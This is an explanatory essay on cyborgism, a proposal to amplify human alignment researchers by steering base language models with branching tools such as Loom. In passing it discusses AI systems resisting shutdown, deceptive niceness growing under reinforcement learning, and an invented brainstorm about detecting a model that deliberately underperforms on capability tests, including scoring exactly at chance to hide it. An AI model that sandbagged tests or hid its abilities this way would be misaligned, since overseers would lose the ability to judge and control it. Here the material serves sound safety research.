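# Cyborgism: amplifying human alignment researchers with language models

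## Language models as simulators, and where cyborgism came from

Cyborgism is a proposal for speeding up AI alignment research by having a human researcher work closely with a language model. The model supplies text and associations, and the human supplies all the goals, mainly by choosing which of the model's many possible continuations to keep. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus set out the proposal in an online post, *Cyborgism* (2023). By "cyborg" they mean a person at a keyboard, without any implant, who has special software and a trained feel for how the model behaves. The proposal depends on a view of what language models are that janus had worked out a few months earlier in the essay *Simulators*.

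Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. It is hard partly because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train the system on data and then observe what it does, and behaviour that looks right during training may come from goals that differ from the intended ones. This difference does little harm in a weak system but could do great harm in a powerful one, since almost any goal gives the system a reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. Kees calls the outcome to avoid "disempowerment", in which humans lose control of the long-term future to one or more such systems. It ranges from a hijacked civilisation to extinction. Alignment researchers are therefore racing against capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful and so shortens the time left to solve the problem.

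### Prediction, sampling and post-training

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, typically a large part of the public internet. They run a passage through the model, compare its probabilities with the token that follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token more probable next time. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent and 4.61 when p is 1 per cent.

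This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the word frequencies in the training text. Suppose that in this text the words "the ship sailed into the" precede "harbour" six times in ten and "port" the other four. A model that gives the two words 60 and 40 per cent has an average penalty of 0.67, while a model that gives them 90 and 10 per cent has an average penalty of 0.98. Matching the text includes matching its errors, so if people often get some fact wrong in writing, a good predictor gives the wrong version a high probability too.

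To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling. A base model has no built-in way to distinguish the user's words from those it has generated, so each sampled token becomes evidence about what kind of document this is. A small early difference can therefore lead two runs from the same opening text, or prompt, to produce quite different documents.

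A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, and at T = 2 it becomes about 55/45. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to cyborgism by ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees, recommends values from 0.5 to just above 1 and reports that users mostly get gibberish above 1.5. It also describes janus's picture of text generation as a "multiverse", in which all the texts that could follow a prompt form a tree and a single run traces one branch.

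A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It has learned a lot about the world, because that knowledge helps it predict text, but nobody has trained it to be useful. If you type in a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. ChatGPT is a post-trained model, but "GPT" in *Cyborgism* mostly means the base model, so a reader who thinks of ChatGPT will misread much of the post.

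### Agents, genies, oracles and simulators

Before language models worked well, writers on alignment argued about hypothetical machines and sorted them by what would drive their behaviour. Kees borrows three of these types from a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander:

- An agent has a built-in goal and pursues it without further instructions. Someone might build one to stop global warming and then leave it to act.
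- A genie follows orders. On the order to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, it does so and then waits for the next order.
- An oracle answers questions. Asked how best to stop global warming, it produces a plan and leaves the acting to others.

Kees also gives a working definition of an agent as an AI system that people can model well as having goals, and that selects actions to reach them with limited human assistance. A system qualifies if its behaviour fits this description, even if it is not conscious and has no goal explicitly stored inside it.

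The types are more alike than their names suggest. A genie needs all the skills of an agent and differs mainly in stopping to wait. A good oracle has to break a hard question into parts, keep track of a long chain of reasoning, and have current facts about the world. Kees concludes that it looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. The post leaves open whether a genie or an oracle would be safer to run, but claims that anyone who works out how to build either one has done much of the work of building an agent.

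In *Simulators* (September 2022), janus argued that a base model belongs to none of these types. Depending on the prompt, it can produce text in which somebody pursues a goal or answers a question correctly, or text in which somebody does the reverse. *Simulators* calls such a model a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text simulacra (singular simulacrum).

A base model is related to the characters it simulates as the laws of physics are related to the people they govern. The same laws govern a student who gets an algebra question wrong and the student at the next desk who gets it right, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the laws are weak at algebra. Similarly, a poor answer from a base model primarily reflects the character that the prompt set up. One user quoted in the essay told the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself, and its first output was the correct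 answer.

A story can contain several simulacra with conflicting aims, and any of them may vanish when the scene changes. The essay generalizes this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents pursuing any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Predicting people more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to simulate people with better aims.

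The most important claim for cyborgism is that a simulator does not steer its own text. One could instead think of the model as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have reason to nudge documents towards easy, repetitive passages, improve itself, and resist shutdown, because all of these would help it predict.

The essay's answer is based on how training works. During training, the model predicts each token in passages that people have already written, and its predictions have no effect on which token comes next. Training therefore never favours a prediction for its consequences. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system's actions change what happens afterwards, and the training signal depends on the result. Kees makes the same point in terms of time, saying that the model treats the text as something that has already happened and only has to guess how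 it went.

The argument's proponents acknowledge some of its limits. In a footnote, Kees allows that a model may give up some accuracy on the next token to do computation that helps with later ones, since training lowers the penalty across the whole passage. This is a form of looking ahead, but it is not the same as picking a token in order to change the tokens that follow. The argument also assumes that training on prediction yields a system that only predicts. A network might acquire other tendencies that predict the training text equally well, which janus lists as an open question.

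A more practical worry is that a simulator without goals can still write a character who has them. The simulator's own lack of goals hardly matters if it writes a capable schemer's plan and somebody carries the plan out.

The word "simulator" has also caused confusion. A weather simulation steps a model of the atmosphere forward in time, so the word suggests that a language model does the same with an author's mind. But predicting some texts requires work the author never did. Suppose a document gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The author started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is hard. It is therefore safer to apply the word to the sampling loop and not to the model's internal computation. In the loop, the text so far is the state of a small world, and each new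 token moves that world forward one step.

In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees claim even less for the simulator frame. They don't claim that it describes what the model really is, only that it is evocative and so helps people better predict what a model will do. This is a fair defence of a working metaphor, but a metaphor cannot support a claim about safety. The reason to think a base model does not steer is the argument about training, which would be equally strong or weak if janus had picked a word other than "simulator".

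### From AI Dungeon to the 2023 post

The ideas began with AI Dungeon, an online text adventure in which OpenAI's GPT-3 narrated and the player typed actions. In the summer of 2020 GPT-3 was new, and the game was the only public way to use it. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus recalls spending hours a day there. janus soon stopped taking turns with the model and let it write almost without interruption, stepping in only to edit a phrase or have it regenerate a passage.

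For the first month or two the results were chaotic, and historical scenes slid into surrealism and horror. The personalities janus had set up at the start lasted surprisingly well, in part because janus kept rejecting continuations that spoiled them. The first continuation was usually far worse than what janus could get after several retries, but each retry took about fifteen seconds. So janus wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. After gaining direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom, a program that stores continuations as a branching tree. The intensive period lasted about six months, and then janus switched to things "like communicating with humans".

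The theory came later, at Conjecture, an alignment company that started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. janus wrote *Simulators* there. In Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the staff called the essay popular and hoped that it had sharpened people's intuitions, but reported that more experienced alignment researchers, who already had intuitions about such models, did not find the framing helpful. They also thought they had spent too many months on it. They were severe about the company's work in general, judging that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

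The word "cyborgism" also comes from Conjecture. Kees and janus credit it to Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, and thank Leahy and Daniel Clothiaux in particular for helping to develop the ideas. "Cyborg" is a contraction of "cybernetic organism" and dates from the early 1960s, when it referred to a body with built-in machinery to help it adapt to new environments.

The proposal was also a response to OpenAI's recently released alignment plan, in which language models would do a growing share of the research while people mostly supervised. Kees saw many objections to this plan but no strong alternative that also took the risks of automation seriously, and offered cyborgism as another strategy. A footnote criticizes the wording of such plans, which often make AI the subject of sentences about work that only people used to do.

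The post appeared in February 2023. Kees wrote most of the main text, and janus wrote the appendix. Two programmes for new alignment researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, hosted work on the agenda in their 2023 editions. *The Compleat Cybornaut* concedes that cyborgism and the simulator idea were then mostly theoretical speculation, though informed by considerable practical experience with models. The AI Safety Camp team wanted to give these hunches slightly more support by working with models, documenting the experience, and building tools and datasets for others. Among other things, they hoped to produce a library of prompts for fields such as fiction, philosophy and alignment, so that someone who knew a field would not need hours to get useful work out of a model.

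All of this described the models of 2020 to 2022. In the appendix, janus reports using base models almost exclusively, including davinci (the original GPT-3) and code-davinci-002. ChatGPT, the post's usual example of a post-trained model, was less than three months old when the post came out. The leading systems of late 2026 are post-trained agents. Developers start with a base model, then train it to complete long tasks with software tools and little human help. This training scores outputs by their consequences, so the argument that a predictor never steers its own text applies at most to the base models, not to the agents built from them.

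## What cyborgism proposes and the argument for it

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus aim to get as much useful research as possible out of language models before humanity loses control to an AI agent, without bringing that day closer. The argument has five steps:

1. Unless people coordinate to prevent it, one or more powerful autonomous agents will eventually disempower humanity.
2. An automated research assistant needs abilities that base models lack and that every agent needs. Genies and oracles need them too.
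3. Anyone who adds these abilities to a language model brings dangerous agents closer, and so shortens the time left for alignment research.
4. Simulators are already useful to researchers without these abilities. They will become more useful as models improve and as people get better at using them.
5. Researchers should therefore leave the simulator as it is and have a human supply the missing agency.

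Kees presents the danger from agents as a core claim but doesn't argue for it in the post. Opinions on it differ greatly. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about artificial superintelligence, describes a group of people who consider even a 50 per cent chance of human survival far too optimistic. The pessimist adds that a superintelligence would differ systematically from present language models, even if research on those models produced it. The rest of the argument for cyborgism requires only that agents are dangerous enough to make the time before they arrive valuable.

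Kees explains why people think of research assistants first by comparing them to the earliest cars, which were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. People who want to automate research likewise keep the existing process and try to have a machine do one of its tasks instead of a person. Language models do badly at such tasks, so developers try to fix the models, and until they succeed, the assistant is good only for narrow jobs. By the time it is good enough to change the pace of research, Kees expects somebody to be close to building an agent that threatens everyone. The period in which automated assistants are both very useful and still safe would therefore be short.

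Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) partly supports the claim that adding agency adds danger. Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose work on the brain Kees cites, argues that training on text prediction is safer than reinforcement learning. A model trained on human text behaves roughly like the people in that text, and people who act kindly are usually not hiding a ruthless plan. RLHF mostly favours some of these learned behaviours over others, and Byrnes expects it to leave the ratio of sincere to deceptive niceness about the same. He expects the deceptive share to grow under reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, because that training rewards success by any means.

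Fixing some of language models' flaws is probably much more dangerous than fixing others, but Kees treats nearly all such fixes as steps towards an agent. Byrnes also expects the most dangerous AI to come from a new kind of system that uses the brain's learning methods and doesn't imitate text. If he is right, making language models more coherent or reliable would shorten the time until dangerous AI by less than Kees supposes.

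### Four weaknesses and the strengths in them

Kees lists four abilities that base models lack, and finds a use for each lack. The research uses in the last column are illustrations.

| Missing ability | What goes wrong | Matching strength | A use in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The text wanders and doesn't converge on a result | Divergence: a small edit sends it in a new direction | Follow one proposal into several different objections |
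| Long-term coherence | The text loses its thread or gets stuck in a loop | Fresh starts: a new prompt removes all earlier thinking | Restate a stuck problem and sample new approaches |
| Grounding in reality | The model has only general knowledge and the prompt | Many roles: it can write as anyone, under any assumption | Have a simulated critic attack a draft |
| Robustness | Quality varies widely between samples | High variance: the best samples can be very good | Read many answers to an open question and keep one |

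A goal-directed agent's behaviour tends to converge, so if something knocks it off course, it finds another way to the same goal. A base model generates text without such a goal. Suppose a researcher has written half a page proposing that one AI system should check another's work. The model might continue with a defence of the proposal, a list of references or a blog comment making fun of it, which makes it a poor assistant for finishing the proposal. But if the researcher adds the words "This fails when the two systems", the model will continue that line of thought as readily as any other. An agent set on completing the proposal would tend to steer the text back to it.

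Language models have trouble staying coherent over long tasks, partly because there is a hard limit on how much text they can take in at once. *The Compleat Cybornaut* puts this limit at 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, a few pages, and at up to 32,000 for GPT-4. One mistake also makes further mistakes more likely, so a long experiment plan can drift away from the question it was meant to answer. But a base model can start fresh in a way that a researcher who has spent a month on one definition can't. Deleting the failed attempts from the prompt removes them completely, and the next samples start from only the statement of the problem.

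A base model's only grounding in the current situation is its prompt. It can't identify today's date or the experiments a team ran last week unless the prompt includes them. Because it isn't tied to one situation, it can also write as a hostile referee, or as a historian in 2060 explaining why a popular alignment plan failed. It readily works from false or impossible assumptions. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes using GPT to criticize ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers and to generate comment sections for unpublished drafts. Kees found it much harder to get ChatGPT to explore unlikely hypotheticals, and hard to move it out of its role as a helpful assistant.

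**Robustness.** The company behind a mass-market product has to care about its worst answers, but a researcher looking for ideas can discard those and use only the best. Suppose one answer in twenty contains an idea worth keeping. The chance that sixty independent answers include at least one such idea is then 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The researcher still has to read all sixty and recognize the good ones.

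In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives a partly invented example of how much ability a base model might hold and how hard it can be to get out. The chance that a model correctly answers a difficult request for a proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after training on text, 1 per cent after RLHF, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. On these numbers, training on text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, so nearly all of the ability is already in the base model. But someone using only the base model needs about a thousand samples for each correct proof, and a way to tell which one is correct.

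Kees adds several advantages that don't come from weaknesses. A base model has very broad knowledge, writes quickly and in parallel, and doesn't get bored by tedious work. Unlike with a human colleague, the user can see the probability it gives to each possible next token, and can restore a productive state months later by reusing a saved prompt.

High variance is the most doubtful of the four strengths for alignment in particular. In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees distinguish "variance friendly" fields from "variance hostile" ones. A story can continue after an odd turn, which can pass for the author's choice, but a single false claim in a scientific paper may lead the model to continue as though it were writing a bad paper. They place moral philosophy towards the friendly side because a range of possible answers can be useful there. Technical alignment probably falls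 on the hostile side, since there are probably few ways to design an aligned intelligence.

They answer by dividing a research project into stages. A range of suggestions from a model could help with choosing a method, designing a setup or writing up results. They thought the models of 2023 could roughly manage summaries of earlier work, but decent new theories, theorems and experiments seemed beyond them. This is a much smaller role than the original post hoped for. Kees wanted people and simulators to do "unprecedented forms of cognitive work" together. Summarizing the literature is not new, and invented references are a serious problem when doing it.

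The simpler claim that simulators were already useful has more support, but most of it is janus's testimony. janus credits GPT-3 with new framings for alignment ideas and many suggestions that a collaborator later came up with independently. janus also says the model was still too weak to directly help much with alignment research.

### Oracles and narrow tools

Kees rejects building an oracle as an alternative to an agent because a good oracle would need the same four abilities. For instance, correct answers are only a small fraction of the texts that could follow a question on the internet, so a developer has to make the model aim at correct answers, which already adds some goal-directedness.

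The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to agreeing about oracles that can answer any question. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. But Bostrom also counts calculators as oracles, and as superintelligent ones within their narrow field. A calculator is extremely robust even though it has no goals, no long train of thought and no information about the date, so robustness, at least, is possible without agency. Kees grants something similar later in *Cyborgism*, giving a more accurate Wikipedia as an example of a tool that becomes more useful without becoming more like an agent.

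It is less clear that narrow oracles would be enough. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Such a machine might be safe to build, but the entry offers no way to use it to save the world. The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful. *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* describes his view that developers could build many separate AI services, each very good at certain research problems, and human researchers would use the results to build something new. Somebody could in theory automate every part of AI research and join the parts together, but this would be a strange project that nobody would choose first.

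Kees's premise therefore holds up fairly well for general oracles but fails for narrow ones. Drexler's arrangement also leaves the planning to people and can be more reliable than a base model, so researchers who want to avoid agents have options besides leaving language models as they are. They could also combine the two approaches within cyborgism, for example by having a simulator suggest conjectures and a narrow tool check the proofs.

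### Bias and knowledge

Kees argues that researchers don't need some of the repairs anyway. *Cyborgism* presents OpenAI's further training mainly as a way to fix behaviour that would embarrass a company, such as a model writing a racist manifesto. Alignment researchers don't sell a product to the public, so they don't need to worry about such behaviour.

A commenter on the post objected that there are real faults behind the bad publicity. If a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when nothing in the prompt sets up a character who would say so, the commenter argued, this suggests a problem with how the model forms and weighs beliefs about the world. Much of the research on algorithmic bias tries to repair errors that models inherit from their training data, and alignment researchers should want these repairs as much as anyone.

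The commenter has a good point. Because base models reproduce common errors, they can distort alignment research in ways unrelated to offensive language. Suppose most online discussion dismisses an approach to alignment because of one popular but mistaken blog post. Most of the model's continuations will then repeat the dismissal, and a researcher choosing among eight of them may never see the case for the approach.

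Two points support Kees. A base model can write as many different people, so one bad sentence is weak evidence about everything it has learned, and a prompt that sets up a well-informed defender of the approach may produce the missing argument for it. Training a model to avoid an offensive sentence also doesn't necessarily correct the mistaken association behind it. Kees concedes in a footnote that techniques like RLHF have advantages, and claims only that doing without them widens what researchers can try. The objection doesn't refute this weaker claim, but it does refute the claim that researchers needn't worry about such faults, because researchers who leave the model unrepaired have to find and correct its errors themselves.

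### What counts as a cyborg

The definition in *Cyborgism* is stricter than "a person who uses a language model". A cyborg is a human-in-the-loop process, meaning one in which a person takes part throughout, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The human operates GPT with the help of specialized tools.
- The human has deep intuitions about how GPT behaves.
- The human can predict its behaviour at some level, well enough that the tools "extend human agency rather than replace it".

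Strictly, "cyborg" refers to the whole process, though Kees and janus also use it for the person. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies out the answer is not a cyborg by this definition, even if the answer is good.

Kees's example of the opposite of a cyborg is a genie, a black box. The human hands it all agency, and it optimizes the world. Another commenter fairly pointed out that this sounds more like what Bostrom calls a sovereign, since a genie carries out one command and waits for the next. The contrast with a cyborg is the same under either name. If a researcher wants a plan for testing whether a model is honest, a genie returns a finished plan or carries it out, and the researcher learns nothing about the choices it made along the way. A researcher working as a cyborg makes those choices paragraph by paragraph and sees some of the alternatives.

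A human consulting an oracle looks more similar to cyborgism, because in both cases a person reads text and decides what to do. ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees call the difference "subtle and important" in *The Compleat Cybornaut*. An oracle might bring in some features of an agent unnoticed, whereas a cyborg makes the model's output part of their own thinking and continuously corrects its direction. However, the human can become a bottleneck, and the pair may get much less done than an AI agent would. Alignment researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax.

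The definition rests on a picture of thinking as a journey across a mental landscape. Most steps follow from habits and associations, and a few follow from what the thinker wants. One step of the second kind achieves little, but many in the same direction bring the thinker to a chosen result. Kees takes this coordination by preferences to be what makes an agent an agent. A simulator takes structured steps without such coordination. Prompting it is like rolling a ball over uneven ground, where the motion follows strict laws but becomes harder to predict the further the ball rolls. Good operators need an intuition for how the simulator behaves, and they need to intervene often.

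If a researcher brings an AI agent into the work, the agent's preferences can start to influence where the thinking goes. This does no immediate harm if they agree with the researcher's, but they are hidden in a neural network where the researcher can't inspect them. In a cyborg, the human and the AI both contribute steps of thought, but only the human's preferences coordinate them. Kees says the human is in control because "the human is the only one steering". That is a stronger claim than that the human has the last word, and several commenters doubted it. Kees also acknowledges that nobody has formalized the relevant notion of agency, so people building these systems would have to judge for themselves whether the human is the source of it.

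The practical plan is to build more tools like Loom and train alignment researchers to use them. These tools give a person fast, detailed control over a simulator without changing what kind of system it is. They could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to show how quickly the model settled on a prediction or whether it is drawing on earlier parts of the text. The training is meant to help researchers develop an intuition for the model and then do important work with it.

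Kees suggests some tasks that might suit a trained researcher. GPT's broad knowledge could help it recognize that a problem resembles one in a distant field, much as a visiting graduate student may spot what a group of stuck undergraduates missed. It could also translate a formal argument into an intuitive explanation for someone who knows less mathematics, so that people from different backgrounds could work together. Kees calls the agenda "still relatively high level". The post doesn't set a test for whether the training has worked, and one possible failure Kees lists is that the whole approach might make no real difference.

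### The neocortex prosthesis

The longer-term vision is to connect a person and a model so closely that the model works like an extra piece of neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Kees calls this a neocortex prosthesis, but admits to knowing very little about the brain and having no background in neuroscience.

The idea relies on three claims. The first is that most of the brain starts out untrained and learns during a person's lifetime. The second is that most of this learning consists of prediction, in which the brain guesses what it will perceive and adjusts when it is wrong. The third is that the resulting inner model generates possibilities in a similar way to GPT, and Kees considers this claim the most tenuous. Kees supports the claims with predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, and with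 the success of prediction as a way to train AI systems. Kees also points to dreams as evidence. A mind needs to compress what it sees in order to reason about it, but it is surprising that it can also run the process backwards and produce scenes in dreams vivid enough to mistake for reality.

If people already have a simulator in their heads, the ways they use it may carry over to GPT. Many people can "hear" what an absent friend would say about a plan. Some generate a flood of half-formed ideas and discard most of them, which Kees calls babble and prune. Others imagine that a project has already failed and let the reasons come to mind. From these habits, Kees sketches five steps, in order of increasing strangeness and with a warning that they are extremely speculative:

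1. People learn to use GPT in the ways they use their own imagination.
2. Developers build software that makes this faster and more natural, as Loom does for babble and prune.
3. Developers adjust the model with data from such sessions, possibly making a personal version for each user.
4. Users share their personal models, so that several minds can connect through them.
5. Hardware widens the connection, for example by recording electrical brain activity (EEG) or tracking eye movements, and by feeding information back through augmented reality.

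For the first claim about the brain, Kees cites Byrnes as saying that only 4 per cent of it is hard-coded. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes has since changed the corresponding figure of 96 per cent learned to a more cautious "more than 90 per cent". This is the share of brain volume in regions that start out useless and learn to be useful. It doesn't measure how much of a person's knowledge is innate, and Byrnes stresses that even these regions have inborn learning rules and wiring. He isn't sure how mainstream his hypothesis is. Many evolutionary psychologists would reject it because they believe the cortex has specialized abilities built in. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar brain, with a cortex that begins almost like an untrained network and a separate, mostly fixed steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

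Byrnes is much more skeptical of the comparison with GPT. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls the way language models learn "profoundly disanalogous to how brains work". When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. A person who hears someone else speak also learns to predict the sounds, but predicting sounds is different from sending commands to one's own mouth. People imitate others when they want to, and often they don't, but a pretrained model's imitation doesn't depend on any desire.

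This objection weakens the case for the prosthesis less than it might seem to. Kees wants the model to make predictions and the human to supply the goals, a division of labour similar to the one between the cortex and the steering system. The connection between user and model is far narrower than the one in the brain, though, since a user can only edit text and choose among passages on a screen. The first two steps don't depend on the brain theory, because anyone can ask for an imaginary critic's opinion whether or not the brain contains something like GPT. The later steps require more similarity between the brain and the model, since adjusting a model to be "in sync" with its user's inner simulator, as Kees puts it, makes sense only if the two have enough in common. It also means changing the model, which the rest of the argument is for leaving alone, and Kees warns that careless work of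 this kind could turn into ordinary capabilities research.

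## Steering text by selection with Loom and later tools

Loom, the main example of a cyborg's tool in *Cyborgism*, lets users edit text stored as a tree. Each node holds a passage, and the passages on the path from the root to any node make up one continuous document. At any node the user can ask for several continuations, and Loom saves all of them as children of that node, including the ones the user doesn't choose.

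This design appeared in print two years before the cyborgism post. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) report on several months of building and testing writing tools that arrange GPT-3's continuations in a tree. They call this tree a multiverse, after the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch.

A story can branch because its future is open, as when the hero may or may not find a way out. It can also branch because the text so far leaves facts unstated, such as whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil, and different continuations fill them in differently. This second kind of branching can also show researchers where their own drafts are ambiguous. If a draft mentions "the overseer" without making clear whether it is a person or a program, some continuations will describe a person and others a program.

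janus traces the name to the model's own output. In a story that janus was steering with the multi-copy AI Dungeon app, a character broke off in the middle of a fight to describe a "Loom of Time" for pruning branches and weaving the rest into one history. janus steered another character into asking about it, and one of the branches that followed contained an operating manual for the device. janus was sure that the manual would never have appeared without all the earlier choices among continuations, but also felt that much more had come out of the system than had gone in.

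### A session on an alignment question

Suppose a researcher wants ideas for detecting when a model is doing badly on a test on purpose. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hid such an ability would look safe. The session below is invented, but Loom's public code page, socketteer's *loom*, lists a command for each step.

1. The researcher writes half a page in the form of minutes from a research meeting. It ends just as somebody asks how anyone would notice a model failing a test deliberately.
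2. The researcher asks for eight continuations of about a paragraph each. Three repeat the question in other words, two wander off to the next item on the agenda, and one cites an invented study. In another, a speaker points out that a model that knows nothing should still get a quarter of four-option questions right by luck, so a score well below a quarter suggests that it is avoiding the right answers. In the last, a speaker suggests training the model briefly on correct answers to see whether the ability suddenly appears.
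3. The researcher chooses the continuation about four-option questions. The other seven stay in the tree.
4. The chosen passage ends with everybody congratulating the speaker. The researcher deletes that sentence and types "But a careful model would".
5. The edited passage becomes the new branch point, and the researcher asks for five continuations. In one of them, the careful model gets exactly a quarter of the questions right, so that its score looks like guessing. The researcher keeps this one and goes on for two more paragraphs, until the samples start to repeat themselves.
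6. The researcher returns to the node with the eight continuations and follows the one about brief training. The first branch stays as it was.

The researcher now has two possible tests and an objection to one of them. These come from fictional meeting minutes and nobody has checked them, so the researcher still has to work out whether either test is sound before running it.

### janus's working method

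janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing samples and throwing away those that fall short of some standard. Here a person applies the standard, and does so again at every branch point down the tree. janus doesn't fix the number of samples in advance but keeps generating until one is good enough. The number varies with the situation, from fewer than five on average to more than a hundred. The next branch point is usually no more than a paragraph away.

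janus's typed contributions tend to be half a sentence or a single word, and more often than not janus writes very little. One reason is that janus often works in styles that are hard to write by hand without spoiling them. The other is that choosing already gives surprisingly precise control. It can act on anything that differs between samples, including what happens next in the story as well as how good the writing is.

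Even for technical subjects, janus puts the idea inside an imagined document, such as a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, and has the model continue it. The largest resulting tree is about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300 pages. janus expects a text's purpose to change along the way and reuses old branches as starting points for new work.

The model code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *Language Ex Machina* from a prompt that contained only the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and the symbol that opens a block quotation. janus chose among the continuations on Loom and made occasional small edits. janus introduces the essay as a demonstration of cyborgism for alignment research, but warns that not everything in it is true and that most of its links lead to addresses that don't exist. janus also says that working on it helped form and express many of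 the ideas behind *Simulators*. Those ideas are mainly about language models, and it is hard to separate what the text contributed from what janus would have thought of anyway.

Reynolds and McDonell were more worried than janus about users who hardly write. When their interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. This was fun, and efficient for exploring what might happen, but Reynolds and McDonell wanted the model and the writer to inspire each other. So they began adding features that require work from the writer. One was a place for notes outside the tree, because users kept a separate file open for passages they liked. Another let a node have several parents, so that a writer could bring two storylines to the same ending.

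The designers' evidence from users comes from five beta testers, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with GPT-3. Three reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. Testers also found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories consistent by choosing among continuations, even though GPT-3 could read only a few pages at a time. But flaws in the interface could easily damage a tester's feeling of owning the work. These are the designers' own reports on fiction writers, with no comparison group using an ordinary editor, so they give little reason to expect that choosing among continuations would improve research.

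### How much selection can do

Suppose a fraction q of the model's continuations have a property the user wants, such as raising a new objection. The chance that at least one of N independent samples has it is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With q = 0.1 and N = 8, the chance is 57 per cent.

Each further demand makes q smaller. If the user also wants a particular speaker to raise the objection, and this independently happens in one sample out of ten, q falls to 0.01 and the chance to about 8 per cent. janus noticed this limit in practice and found it possible to control any feature of the text, but only so many at once.

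Selecting in short steps avoids much of the limit. Suppose that each paragraph of a twenty-paragraph text has to meet a standard that one sample in ten meets. Generating whole texts until one succeeded would take about 10²⁰ texts on average. Selecting one paragraph at a time would take about ten samples per paragraph, or 200 in total.

This comparison assumes that one good paragraph doesn't change the chances that the next will be good. It may lower them, since an attractive passage can lead nowhere, and then the user has to go back up the tree. It may also raise them, because a base model's continuation depends on what kind of document the text so far suggests. That would explain why isolated insights turned into chains of insights after janus started choosing among a dozen continuations at once. At times janus was almost convinced that AI Dungeon had upgraded the model, which it had not.

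Information theory limits how much of the finished text can come from the user's choices. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one passage out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight supplies at most 3 bits, and twenty such choices supply at most 60.

The same limit applies to probabilities. The user can choose a passage only if it appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Choosing among eight samples can therefore make a passage at most eight times more likely, and twenty such choices in a row can make a whole text at most 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times more likely than it would be under unaided sampling.

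That factor is enormous, but any particular text of this length is extremely unlikely to begin with. Twenty passages of 100 tokens contain 2,000 tokens. Assuming an average of 2 bits per token, it takes about 4,000 bits to pick out one such text from all those the model could write. The user's 60 bits are 1.5 per cent of this. The user sets the direction and the model fills in nearly everything else, which matters for how much control the human has. It also explains janus's feeling that so much more came out than went in.

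The count measures information and ignores importance. A single bit can settle whether an essay argues for or against a plan.

Typing can supply more information than choosing. If the user types a word that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, that word supplies about 10 bits, while choosing three times from eight options supplies at most 9. janus believes that most of the steering comes from selection. This may be true of passages in which janus types nothing, but half a sentence typed by janus could easily supply more information than the choices around it.

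The main cost of selection is reading. The table shows what the user gets from one choice among different numbers of passages.

| Passages read (N) | Chance that at least one has the property, if q = 0.1 | Most bits from one choice | Bits per passage read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 57% | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 96% | 4.9 | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 6.6 | 0.07 |

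Choosing from twice as many passages doubles the reading but adds only one bit of information to the choice. Reading three at a time gives the most bits per passage, and janus's average of under five is close to that, though janus doesn't give this as a reason. A user looking for something rare still has to read many samples.

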